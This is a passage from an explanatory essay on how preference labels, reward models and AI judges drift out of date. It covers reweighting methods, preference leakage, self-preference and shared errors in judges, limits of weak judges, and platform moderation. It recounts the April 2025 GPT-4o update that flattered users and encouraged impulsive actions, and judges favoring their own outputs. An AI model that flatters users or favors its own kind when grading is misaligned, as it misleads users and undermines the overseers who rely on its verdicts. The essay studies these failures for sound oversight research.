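If the current chatbot is three times as likely as the original to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of six. The developer trains the chatbot until it stops improving, retrains the reward model on the same labels with updated weights, and then resumes training the chatbot. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. OCRM instead measures this distance from the latest version of the chatbot, since the new reward model should be accurate near it.

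In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, a small model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time. Three rounds of OCRM raised this to 73.6%. On a chatbot task, the gains were about three percentage points. A gold model provided the preference labels and judged the final outputs.

The reweighting may explain only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison with one training run per method, the win rate was 59.6% for ordinary training, 67.5% when only the reference point for the penalty was changed, and 71.7% for OCRM. Extreme weights make training unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues also raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 6 into about 1.002. Some correction remains because long answers can have enormous probability ratios, but it is much weaker than the theory requires.

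OCRM also needs the original model's probability for every answer in the archive. A developer who downloads a dataset with answers from several unnamed chatbots can't calculate the weights.

### Training for discrimination

The second method, MetaRM, starts from a different symptom. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, noticed that as a chatbot changes, its reward model gives more and more similar scores to different answers to the same prompt. MetaRM tries to spread these scores out again:

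1. The current chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, and nobody labels them.
2. The reward model's parameters move a small step in the direction that makes its scores for these answers differ more.
3. At this shifted position, software calculates how the parameters should change to fit the old human labels better.
4. It applies that change to the original parameters, and the cycle repeats.

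The effect is that the reward model learns most from old pairs that also help it tell new answers apart.

Dou and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Human evaluators compared its answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning, using 100 randomly chosen prompts for each task. On prompts testing harmlessness, the new answers won 48% of the comparisons and lost 20% after one round, and won 72% and lost 6% after three. Against ordinary reinforcement learning, MetaRM's best version won 58% and lost 18%. Win rates then fell in the fourth round on dialogue and in the fifth on summaries.

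Spreading out scores doesn't by itself make them more accurate. A reward model that changes its scores for two answers from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.9 and 0.1 separates them more, but if it had the order wrong, its error is now larger. The human comparisons suggest that MetaRM usually got the order right in the early rounds. The paper checked the reward model's accuracy on the old preference data, so that check couldn't show when this stopped being true.

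### Labelers who would now choose differently

Neither OCRM nor MetaRM can help if the labelers would now make different choices. Suppose 80% of people preferred the longer of two answers in 2022, but only 40% would today. Records in which the longer answer won would need a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 to represent current opinion, and records in which the shorter one won would need a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. OCRM gives both kinds of record the same weight, because it assumes the probability of each choice hasn't changed and cancels it out of the formula. Calculating the right weights would require asking people again. MetaRM also trains on the old choices.

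People can change their choices within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a new order each time. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often on the harder ones.

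Some of the inconsistency in people's labels is noise, which averaging many labels can reduce. But models fitted to the same person's choices in different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. For the least stable participants, a model's predictions usually got worse the more questions they had answered since it was trained.

How a developer should respond depends on why people changed. Many participants relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that the participants may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. A developer can't tell which happened from the choices alone. The participants were also laypeople judging invented cases, and two weeks is short compared with how long a preference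 dataset may be used.

Chatbot labels can be even less consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM, a human feedback dataset. The typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. The prompts weren't identical, so some of the differences may be reasonable.

### Old labels in new systems

Preference datasets often stay in use for years. In 2025, Dou and colleagues trained reward models on summary comparisons that OpenAI released in 2020 and on HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogue preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. Researchers reuse these datasets because they are free and make results easier to compare. But a newer chatbot may write better answers than either option in an old pair.

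When Amazon's translation service adopts a stronger translation model, its human feedback still consists of translators' corrections to an older system's output. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda et al., 2026) calls these "stale preferences". The labels remain true because the corrected translations are still better than the old system's. But the new model's translation is often better than both, except in a few respects such as following the company's style guide.

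Dhaipule and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on such corrections and measured how many translated segments passed all seven of their quality checks. On English-to-Hindi translation, standard DPO made no difference. Training the model to imitate the corrected versions added 1.8 percentage points. Their method, StalePO, added 14.9 points, and professional translators who checked a smaller sample found a gain of 13.8 points.

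StalePO makes the model less likely to write either old version, with a larger reduction for the uncorrected one. One penalty applies if the model becomes less likely to write its own original translation, and another limits how much its choice of each word can change. The model can therefore learn what the translator objected to without copying the rest of the correction. The gain came mostly from style and fluency, and the translators found slightly more errors of meaning than before. On English-to-Turkish, where the researchers hadn't selected corrections that concerned style, the gain was only 4.6 points.

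### Tests on newer answers

Developers need to know whether a reward model still works on answers from newer chatbots. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased, with answers from 20 models and some written by people. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

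The new test is harder for reasons unrelated to the age of the labels, so this drop doesn't measure aging. Random guessing scores 25% on it, compared with 50% on a test with two answers. The best model averaged 84% overall, but only 66% on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

In a second experiment, Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 different reward models. Most decent reward models raised its average score on other tests from 54.1 to about 60. But the results were much worse if the reward model came from a different base model than the chatbot or had learned from a different set of prompts. This was true even of some reward models with top scores on RewardBench 2. A developer who replaces a chatbot with one from another family may therefore need a new reward model, even if the old one still passes a general test.

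*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adjust to users with different tastes. For each prompt, 24 reward models ranked four answers written in different styles according to different preferences. The best model was right 49% of the time. A more direct test of old labels would measure how often a reward model trained years earlier predicts people's choices between answers from a current chatbot.

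### New instructions and the GPT-4o rollback

Preference datasets also suffer from rule drift when a developer changes its instructions to labelers, for instance by asking them to prefer brief answers over thorough ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that change over time. Storing the instruction version with each label would also help, because a developer could then find the labels affected by a change.

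Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Publishing one makes changes in the rules easier to see, but the specification affects a chatbot only if the training rewards reflect it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged this behavior, known as sycophancy. The company completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

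OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

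An invented example shows how a small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward model gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average, the flattering answer scores higher once the ratings make up more than a third of the total. The chatbot would then learn to flatter even if the main reward model were as accurate as before.

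OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting that reward's bias. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch.

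The ratings came from people using ChatGPT, so the labels hadn't outlived the model. Replacing old labels with recent ones doesn't help if the recent ones measure something else. A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked an answer at that moment, whereas a trained labeler can check whether the answer is true or follows the specification.

### Labels written by AI

A developer can also have a language model generate the preference labels. The model gets a prompt, two answers and a written principle, such as "choose the more honest answer", and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The developer can then train a reward model on these labels, as with human ones. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 under the name constitutional AI, with AI-generated labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

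If the principles change, the labeling model can relabel the whole archive. If the chatbot changes, the labeling model can label the new version's answers, so the reward model doesn't have to rely on pairs from an old version. A developer can also record which principle and which model produced each label.

An AI labeler can also revise human labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that differed from a model's in two old datasets, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in OpenAI's summary comparisons. A chatbot trained by DPO on HH-RLHF beat its starting version 51.0% of the time with the original labels and 55.7% with the revised ones. The gain on summaries was less than one point. The paper concludes that the revision corrected more labels than it spoiled. But some of the reversed labels may have recorded real preferences that differed from the model's labels, and a higher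 average win rate wouldn't show this.

The labeling model still has to interpret its principles. Two of them can conflict, for example when an honest answer is unkind, and how the model settles the conflict depends on its own training, which may include old human preferences. The model can also repeat one misreading throughout the archive, like the Umpire in Tencent's system.

AI labels also can't show changes in people's preferences that the principles don't reflect. If users grow tired of long answers but nobody edits the principle that answers should be thorough, relabeling the archive will still produce labels that favor long answers.

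## Models that judge their successors

A language model that writes preference labels is already judging other models. Developers also use judge models to score answers during training, to decide which machine-written examples are good enough to train on, and to compare new models with competing ones. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), these uses spread once judges agreed well enough with people on many open-ended tasks and could work at a scale human annotators couldn't.

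A developer trains a reward model on human preference labels, uses the model's scores to train a chatbot, and then has that chatbot grade its successor's answers or choose its successor's training examples. The people who supplied the original labels may never read anything the successor writes, but their judgments still influence it.

If a successor recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the judge might still approve the answer because it favors a familiar style, because it learned the same wrong dose, or because it can't do the calculation that the dose depends on. These are cases of favoritism, a shared blind spot and a lack of ability, and they need different remedies. A judge from another company would probably help against favoritism, but it would help with the blind spot only if it had learned the right dose, and with the calculation only if it was better at math.

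### Preference leakage

Judges tend to score their own answers highly, and they can also favor models that learned from those answers, so preventing models from grading themselves doesn't remove all of the bias. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) describes three ways in which a judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data. The two can be the same model, one can be a further-trained version of the other or have learned from its output, or both can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

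In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two standard sets of questions.

Let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that judge j awards to the student of model i. The bias of judge i toward its own student, measured against judge j, is

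[WR(i, i) − A]/A, where A = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)]/2.

The preference leakage score is the average of the two judges' biases. Say GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of the comparisons with Gemini's student, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average of the two rates is 50%, and GPT-4o's bias is 20% because 60% is a fifth higher than that average. If there are no ties, Gemini's bias is also 20%, which makes the score 20%.

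The scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 24% with one type of student and 28% with another. For Llama and Gemini they were 16% and 22%, but for GPT-4o and Llama they were only about 0% and 2%. All the large scores involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may write and judge so similarly that neither strongly favors its own student over the other's.

The score also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data. The table gives averages for one type of student. The data and judges came from the GPT and Gemini families, except in the two rows on descent, where a model trained on the judge's answers wrote the new student's data.

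| Relation between judge and source of the data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source descended from judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Source descended from judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The training method mattered too. The 23.6% is for students trained to imitate the large models' answers. When the large models only chose between pairs of answers, and the students were trained on those choices by DPO, the score was 5.2%. This is fairly reassuring for a chain of judges, since a model that supplies only labels seems to pass on less of its preferences than one that writes the training text.

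The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did differ in detectable ways. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the formatting had nearly the same effect. Leakage was also lowest on questions with definite answers, such as math problems. These results suggest that much of the bias comes from a familiar style.

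The evidence from real rankings is weaker. Three models trained on ChatGPT's answers ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with GPT-4 as the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Li and colleagues count this as preference leakage, but three models are too few to rule out that other differences between the leaderboards caused the gap.

### Self-preference and real quality

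A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarizes several attempts to distinguish bias from a real difference in quality. Some researchers use questions with checkable answers, so they can see whether the judge preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong.

Even that isn't conclusive, since a judge can pick a wrong answer just because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore adds a baseline by measuring how much more often a judge chooses its own wrong answer than a wrong answer to the same question from another model of similar ability. If a judge chose its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 37% of the time, self-preference would account for only 3 percentage points. The other 37 would come from the judge's mistakes on hard questions.

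*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a November study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did, and judges favored answers from their own model family by about as much. For seven of the eight judges, the bias remained when the researchers removed the scoring rubric. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would achieve very little.

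Since all the judges rank the same answer, its quality can't explain why the model that wrote it ranks it higher than other judges do. What that model has learned might explain the difference. A model that has learned a wrong dose will include it in its answer and then fail to notice the error when judging. It would be just as likely to accept that dose in an answer from an unrelated model.

### Errors that the judge shares

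Errors that a judge shares with the new model can matter much more than the judge's ordinary oversights. For example, a new model might make 100 errors, and its judge might overlook 20% of the errors the judge wouldn't make itself. If the judge shares none of the 100 errors, it misses 20. If it shares 60, it misses those 60 and 20% of the other 40, for a total of 68.

A second judge helps most if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. If it also independently misses 20% of errors, it would reduce the first total from 20 to 4. If both judges miss the same 60 errors, the second total would fall only from 68 to about 62.

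Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, it is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would by chance both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, an expected agreement of 82%. If they share half their errors, both are right on 85% and both wrong on 5%, an agreement of 90%. Then κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The full version, called CAPA, also accounts for each model's confidence and whether two models give the same wrong answer.

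Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, and this link remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

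In a separate analysis of 130 models, those with higher accuracy also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, judges from other companies will be less and less independent. Question difficulty had only a slight effect on similarity, so the trend probably isn't just due to strong models failing on the same few hard questions. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and from models available by early 2025, which newer ones have since far surpassed.

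Fewer errors can get through even when the model's errors are more similar to the judge's. If a better model makes only 40 errors and the judge shares 32 of them, the judge misses about 34, half as many as the 68 above. But it misses a larger share (84%, compared with 68%), so its verdicts are less informative about the errors that remain.

### The factor-of-two limit

Developers usually most want to evaluate their newest model, which may be better than any available judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much a judge can help in that situation. They assume the developer has human verdicts on a random sample of the model's answers and can get judge verdicts on as many answers as it wants. The developer can use the human verdicts to correct statistically for the judge's bias.

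Their theorem covers judges that agree with the human verdicts at least half the time. If a judge's agreement rate is no higher than the new model's accuracy, no unbiased estimation method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

An example shows why. A model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge flags all 10 wrong answers but also flags 10 correct ones, so it is right about 90 of the 100. The variance of a single human verdict, which determines how many of them the developer needs, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once we know the judge's verdicts, the only uncertainty left concerns the flagged answers. These make up a fifth of the total, and half of them are wrong, so the remaining variance is

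0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Since 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, a thousand human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth as much as 1,800 human labels alone. In general, the multiplier can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most one half under their assumptions, which limits the multiplier to two.

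A judge that approved all 100 answers would also agree with people about 90 of them, yet its verdicts wouldn't save a single label.

Using a weaker judge without human labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. If the developer treats the judge's answers as correct, each additional right answer differs from the judge's and counts as an error. Model A scores 95 and model B scores 90, although B is better. Real models don't improve on each other so neatly, but when the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers to rank ten leading models on a knowledge test, the order changed a lot.

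The limit held in experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, where the multiplier was often well below two. It went above two when the judges were much stronger than the model they evaluated, and slightly above two in one other case, where the judge output its confidence as a probability instead of a yes or no.

The theorem also allows a larger multiplier for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the multiplier can be as high as four. A computer-checked proof is an extreme case, since the software doesn't need to be able to find the proof to check it. Judging whether an essay is fair or a research plan is promising doesn't have this advantage. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limit can apply to human judges if the labels come from crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model.

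Training can improve a judge, but the improvement may not carry over to output from later models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to pick the correct one of two answers to a math problem, using answers from relatively weak and mostly older models. With each of three training methods, all three judges were less accurate on answers from stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points and usually reduced accuracy on the weaker models' answers only slightly. Rule drift did not cause the losses, because the correct verdicts never changed.

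### Students that outdo their teachers

A model that can't accurately grade a stronger one may still be able to teach it. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this possibility, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labeled new examples. The researchers trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

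Their measure, the performance gap recovered, compares the student with its teacher and with a ceiling, which is the same large model trained on correct labels:

(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, but only after the training objective was changed to let the student keep confident answers that conflicted with the labels. The results were much weaker for the reward models behind ChatGPT, which are the case closest to a chain of automated reviewers. Students trained in the ordinary way on that task usually closed only about 10% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and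 what they could achieve when trained on correct labels.

Goel and colleagues repeated the method with newer open models on 15 language tasks. The students were right 75.1% of the time at first, and their smaller but specially trained teachers 79.2%. Students trained on the teachers' labels reached 82.5%, and the ceiling was 86.3%. By these averages, the students recovered

(82.5 − 79.2)/(86.3 − 79.2) ≈ 46%

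of the gap. They did so partly by ignoring their teachers' mistakes. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 72% of the time. It was wrong on the other 28%, where correct labels would have taught the same model the right answer, so some of the teacher's errors probably did get through.

Students also learned things from their teachers that the ceiling model hadn't learned from correct labels. They were right on 42% of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues therefore argue that the real ceiling is higher, at 89.2%, because a student could combine all the knowledge in the teacher and the ceiling model. Against that ceiling, the students recovered only a third of the gap.

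Student models gained more on tasks where their errors initially differed from their teacher's, though controlling for differences in accuracy weakened this link. Similarity is therefore a problem for teaching as well as judging. If models' errors become more alike, students will learn less that is new from their teachers and be less likely to reject their teachers' mistakes.

### Judging safety research

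AI companies may soon want models to choose which safety research to pursue, a task with no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models predict the choices of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

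At first, other researchers agreed with a given researcher's preference 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often the same proposal could appear. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time.

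The best of the tested models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 guessing models would typically get close to 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so it may have some real ability, but the evidence is weak. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

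Models made some of the errors because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points, so a better prompt might bring their accuracy closer to the experts'.

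However, the experts spent only about six minutes on each proposal before the discussion and four minutes discussing it. Their labels also record which proposals they preferred, not which ones would have led to useful research, so a model with better judgment than the experts could get a low score on TASTE.

Anthropic already uses its own models to rate how much of its research they do. Relying on these ratings, it estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Deciding who led a piece of work is probably easier than deciding whether a proposal is promising, but the raters belong to the same family as the model they rate, so they could favor it.

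A constant bias wouldn't explain the increase. If the ratings overstated Claude's share by half in both months, the true figures would be about 17% in August and below 0.7% in February, still a steep rise. But the bias could have changed, for example if a newer Claude model writes more convincing reports of its work. People could check this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

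### What a judge has to see

Even a capable and impartial judge can miss an error if it doesn't see the sources an answer was supposed to be based on. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of someone who asked an AI system what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this reply checked it three separate times and found no error. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

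On a test of whether claims match their sources, three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the sources and between 0.78 and 0.80 with them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest judge with the sources scored far higher than the most expensive one without them. In one experiment, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text.

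Extra material can also mislead a judge. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries the original article, then added a correct summary as a reference. Adding the reference erased 82% of the precision gained from the article, perhaps because the judge faulted acceptable summaries that differed from the reference. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

Mistaken verdicts do more damage when a model acts on them. In one experiment, a model had to write answers that met specific constraints, and its first drafts met 84% of them. After it revised the drafts using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the task, they met only 70%. They met 87% when the model was just told to revise, without comments, and 90% when it was given an exact list of the constraints it had missed. Most judges see the user's request, so this was an unusually severe test. But the damage was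 nearly as great in a smaller experiment where the judge saw the request but not the constraints. Developers often put such constraints in a separate set of instructions that standard judging prompts leave out.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, so the measurements are a better guide than the theory.

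A model that judges an automated reviewer has to see the rules, but it may not apply them. Its verdict may instead reflect what its earlier training taught it to treat as harmful. Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TenetBench*, where a judge decides whether a chatbot's answer breaks a particular clause of a professional code of ethics, such as a rule for notaries or school psychologists. They took answers that the judge had called violations and replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge reversed 91% of its verdicts, so it was mostly applying the clause it had been given. The remaining 9% aren't necessarily mistakes, because professions share some rules, such as keeping clients' information confidential.

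## Keeping an automated reviewer tied to current human judgment

After a platform changes a rule, it needs to know which of its old verdicts are now wrong and whether its reviewers and models are applying the new rule. It can't learn either from its archive of past decisions, so people have to judge cases again. Methods for doing this differ in how many cases people must judge and how the platform uses their judgments.

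### Golden sets with versions

A golden set is a small collection of items, carefully labeled by experts, that a platform uses to test its other reviewers and its models. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest maintains one. Specialists label the items, and each label is tied to a fixed version of the rules.

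When the rules change, the specialists relabel the existing items. Pinterest keeps the old labels to see which kinds of content went from allowed to prohibited or vice versa, but it tests reviewers and models against only the new labels.

Suppose new rules reverse the verdicts on 100 of 1,000 items. A model that was right 90% of the time under the old rules, and hasn't adapted, will still be right on about 810 of the other 900 items. It will be right on only about 10 of the reversed items, the ones it used to get wrong. Its accuracy falls to 82%, and the reversed items account for the whole loss.

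The comparison is reliable only if the specialists' own standards haven't changed. If they have become stricter since they made the first labels, some of that change will look like an effect of the new rules. They could check for this by also relabeling a few items under the old rules.

A golden set can also fall behind because people post new kinds of content. Pinterest trains a model to estimate how likely a given image is to be in the set already. The specialists mostly label images with low estimates, so they spend their time on content the set doesn't cover yet.

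On Pinterest's golden set for adult content, the majority vote of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. GPT-5, using one of two prompts, was 0.9 points more accurate than a single reviewer. It found 13.5 points more of the violations, but its false alarm rate was 16.5 points higher. False alarms matter more on live traffic than on this set, which has a balanced mix of violations and acceptable images.

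Pinterest now uses a language model instead of three-person votes to estimate how common prohibited content is, which has cut the cost by a factor of more than 30. It runs two regular checks for a decline in quality. One tests the model on the newest golden items to see whether it can handle new content. The other repeats an old test with the same model, prompt and items, so a different result suggests a software fault.

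Developers at Pinterest also use the golden set to improve prompts, revising and retesting each one until it scores well enough. After many rounds, a prompt may suit those items better than it suits the platform. A golden set also can't reveal a mistake that the specialists share. If ordinary reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, Tian and colleagues conclude that the reviewers have misunderstood the rules, which will usually be right.

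### Precedents that moderators can edit

Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, has tried keeping the verdicts outside the model. *Case as Judge* describes how its system, CaseLaw, decides on a new post:

1. A model called NoteCap picks out the most suspicious passages, usually six to eight, and summarizes the post's main claim, topic and style.
2. A second model turns this description into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
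3. Software finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity differs from case to case.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person.

After a rule change, moderators use keywords and example posts to search the library for cases the new rule might affect, and correct their labels. Neither model needs retraining, because the verdicts come from the library.

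The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts that moderators had rated on a four-level scale for hostility between men and women. Experts then added four exemptions, including ones for posts that only explain the law or describe one person without generalizing. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Before the change | After the change |
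|---|---|---|
| Untrained model given the rules | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |
| Untrained model given old cases as examples | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Model trained on labels | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Class-RAG (trained model that also looks up cases) | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |

The trained model lost 11 to 12 points, while CaseLaw lost less than two. However, CaseLaw got the corrected labels. *Case as Judge* never mentions retraining the other model on them, and the numbers suggest it wasn't retrained. The version given old cases as examples was deliberately left with its outdated labels, and it also lost about 11 points.

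A rough calculation supports this. If a model that is right on 77% of posts doesn't change, it will still be right on 77% of the four-fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same, or about 61% of all posts. It can gain at most another 5 points from old mistakes that the new rules make correct. The trained model's scores of 65 to 66 fit this range. The experiment therefore shows how much the new labels help, but not that voting on precedents adapts better than retraining, which worked fairly well for Tencent's ARGUS.

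Relabeling is also most of the human work. If a fifth of the 40,000 library cases need new labels, moderators have to correct 8,000. They will read more than that, because a search also returns cases whose labels should stay the same. If they read two cases for every one they correct, at a minute per case, the work would take 267 hours, or nearly seven weeks for one person. Any case the search misses keeps its old label and still influences the reviewer's decisions. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because annotators had checked all 50,000 posts for exemptions.

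The library has to be large and varied too. CaseLaw's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64.0 with 1,000 cases and 83.8 with 40,000. It fell to 69.5 when three-quarters of the 40,000 cases had near-duplicates, and to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. A platform's ordinary logs probably have both problems, because most posts are harmless and many repeat each other. Somebody therefore has to choose which cases to add.

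### Models that read the rules

A platform can avoid most of this relabeling if a model can reliably apply the written rules directly. However, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested models on images under changing rules and found that they often recognize risky content without reliably following the new rules. In Xiaohongshu's experiment, the untrained model that got the rules in its prompt lost only about four points after the change, but it was the least accurate to begin with.

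*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to base its decisions on the text of the rules. The training data contain the same posts with opposite labels under different rules. For instance, one set of rules might prohibit subtle slights against many groups, while another prohibits only violent threats against a few. A model that had learned only which posts look hateful would get many of these examples wrong.

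The method works only if the rules are clear, so the team tested each set of rules by having a language model reword it. An automated tool then labeled the same posts under both wordings. When the labels differed, people reviewed the post and often clarified the rules. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 90%, then wrote stricter and looser versions of the rules.

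On posts and rules that it hadn't seen in training, CoPE had an F1 score of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. The two tied at 88% on self-harm, and at 84% on a hate speech dataset from outside the project. CoPE was weakest on harassment, at 73%, though GPT-4o scored only 30%. The automated tool produced most of the labels in the team's own tests, so the scores on those tests partly measure how well CoPE reproduces the tool's labels.

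The team also chose rules that suit the method. All of them are in English and need only a yes-or-no answer, and none depends on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. The Myanmar post would have been a poor fit, since the verdict depended on whether the user meant a state or its people. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that requiring clear rules may be useful in itself, because it forces a platform to state its criteria. But some rules are vague because the people who wrote them couldn't agree on anything more exact.

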